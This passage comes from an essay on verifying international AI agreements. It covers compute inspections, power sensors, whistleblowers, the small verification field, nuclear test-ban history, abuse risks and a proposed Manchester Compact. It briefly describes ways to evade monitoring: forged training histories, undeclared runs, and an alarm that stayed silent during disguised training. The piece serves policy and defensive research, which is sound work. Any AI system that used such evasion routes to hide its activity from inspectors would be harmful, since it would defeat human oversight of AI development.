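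The results won't match exactly, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently each time. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, which a cheat could exploit. A state might also invent a plausible history for a model it trained in another way, and Baker and colleagues say that detecting such forgeries requires further tests. Re-running a declared run can't detect an undeclared one. Inspectors would therefore compare the declared computation with what the chips could have done, using power sensors to check for undeclared computation.

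Engineers have begun to build verification systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has installed monitoring equipment on servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes both failures and successes.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

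Governments can also question people about what is going on, or spy on them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A government that secretly trained such a model would have to keep everyone involved quiet. It could use a small, loyal team and watch them closely, and the team could shrink as AI takes over research work. Questioning and spying need little preparation, but nobody can say how reliable they would be.

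Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think inspectors would be enough to verify a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier labs and could read, but not change, the companies' messages, code and computing records. This would expose the companies' secrets, but Choussat and Khoja argue that spies can steal most of them anyway. On this view, an agreement is held up by a lack of political will rather than a lack of technology.

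This is a good reason not to tell politicians that a slowdown must wait for better devices. But a government may tolerate some theft of its secrets and still refuse to hand them all over officially, particularly if they have military uses. Choussat and Khoja themselves expect the two countries to use the time gained by inspections to develop better technical methods.

### Who does the work

In *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya, who helped design the network device, describes why researchers are moving into verification. Cankaya calls it an "orphaned problem", meaning that many influential people had noticed it but nobody had organized a solution. About 40 people met for a workshop in Berkeley to agree on what to build. The field was "still tiny", and Cankaya told potential recruits that "a single person with the right skills can move the needle".

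AI verification is a small field. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that about 15 engineers worldwide work on it full-time, on fewer than a dozen projects, and that total spending on technical research for international agreements is under £15 million. Milton wants the British government to spend more and admits to "talking our own book", but Baker and colleagues report similarly small sums. Funders granted $4.1 million for one type of monitoring hardware in 2024 and expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on related work in 2025.

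One more engineer would increase a workforce of 15 by about 7%, compared with 0.1% at a lab with 1,000 researchers. The work mostly requires knowledge of computer security, networks, chips or cryptography, so many AI researchers would be a poor fit. But the cryptographer who told Carlini that he preferred well-defined proofs could find some to work on in verification.

### What nuclear test bans suggest

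The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) claims that investing in verification now can shape what states are able to agree on later. The history of nuclear testing gives this claim some support.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recounts how, in early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind they couldn't check from a distance.

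As Daley points out, three inspections and seven were both political judgments about how much doubt to accept. No scientist had calculated that three were enough or that seven were necessary, though better seismographs might have narrowed the gap.

Later events fit the claim better. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Milton considers the experiment key to the adoption of verification technology. However, the Cold War was ending at the same time, so better relations may explain much of the change. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all tests, even though technical work since 1963 had made a ban easier to check by allowing seismologists to detect far smaller explosions.

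### Whether the work could be wasted or do harm

The same could happen with AI. People at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about whether ready-made verification tools would change leaders' minds. Some thought they would, because fear of a rival is the usual excuse for racing. Others replied that governments currently want faster AI progress for its own sake.

Verification research matters to an agreement only if leaders come to want one and a lack of tools would otherwise prevent it. If the chance of the first is 20%, and the chance of the second given the first is 25%, the research has a 5% chance of mattering. Because the field is so small, working in it may still be a better use of an engineer's time than making a tiny but certain contribution elsewhere. Leaders may suddenly decide they want an agreement after an accident or an attack, and engineers can't develop and test new hardware in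 a few weeks. Some of the work would be useful even without a treaty, for example to prove to customers that they are getting the AI model they paid for.

A more troubling objection is that governments could abuse the tools. A device that reports how a data center uses its chips could help a government spy on companies or political opponents, and a country that controlled chip licenses could shut down a rival's AI. To limit this risk, Baker and colleagues would monitor only operations that use thousands of chips, let both sides examine the devices, release little more than whether an operation passed, and require several parties to approve any shutdown. They also decline to recommend research on better lie detectors, which would help police states as well as inspectors.

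These precautions protect countries from each other better than they protect citizens from their own government, which could install the same devices and ignore the restrictions. A researcher can reduce this risk by working on devices that report violations rather than ones that can switch chips off. The reports would still be dangerous if misused, so the objection counts against the work.

A partial scheme may also make governments feel safer than they are. Kimpson's corrupted alarm, for example, stayed silent during hidden training. Inspectors can test an alarm by running some training themselves. This would have exposed the problem in one of Kimpson's experiments, but in another the alarm still recognized ordinary training more than 99% of the time while missing the disguised kind. Inspectors therefore need several methods that fail for different reasons, and hostile testing of the sort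 Lucid has arranged. Daley also warns that software which finds more violations in the same data will uncover more secrets, which may make governments less willing to share the data.

Finally, engineers may build verification tools that diplomats don't need. Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims to check first. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the United States and China will develop several overlapping arrangements over one or two years rather than a single arms-control treaty. It adds that China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

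The two governments have so far discussed only modest steps, none of which requires a device on every data center. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they planned to use talks in November to work out how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing models. In September, they had discussed an emergency system for reporting serious incidents, but it wasn't yet operating.

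Engineers can respond by designing for smaller agreements. Daley considers one in which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance, and inspectors would check the declarations without limiting the runs. Engineers also need to work with people from both the United States and China. Cankaya reported that China had essentially no researchers working on verification for treaties, but on November 24, 2026, American, Chinese and other researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check, and how the two countries could do research that both would trust.

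### The proposed Manchester Compact

Six days later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027, Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November.

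10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a compact that would have four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should benefit the public. UK AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

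This makes it more likely that governments will use some verification research, because there is now a date, a forum that includes both rivals, and a proposed role for outside experts. The gain is probably largest for methods of auditing companies, because the expert checks in Burnham's plan are more like METR's access to Anthropic than like American inspectors in a Chinese data center. A power sensor also can't measure human control, so governments would first have to turn the principle of human control into a specific rule, such as requiring a person's approval before an AI system starts a large training run. Inspectors could then look for unapproved runs.

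The call only slightly changes the odds for methods that would let rival states check each other. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, found no language of rivalry about AI in 71 G20 documents, but the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 were voluntary. A similar voluntary agreement might rely only on companies' own reports, which can't replace outside checks (United Nations, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025).

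Researchers could still use the year before the summit to show what verification can do. Around 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. Milton suggests holding similar mock inspections in British data centers, which would require neither a treaty nor China's consent. If the inspectors failed to find a hidden training run, or learned too much about the operator's models, engineers would know what to fix before governments had to rely on the inspection equipment.
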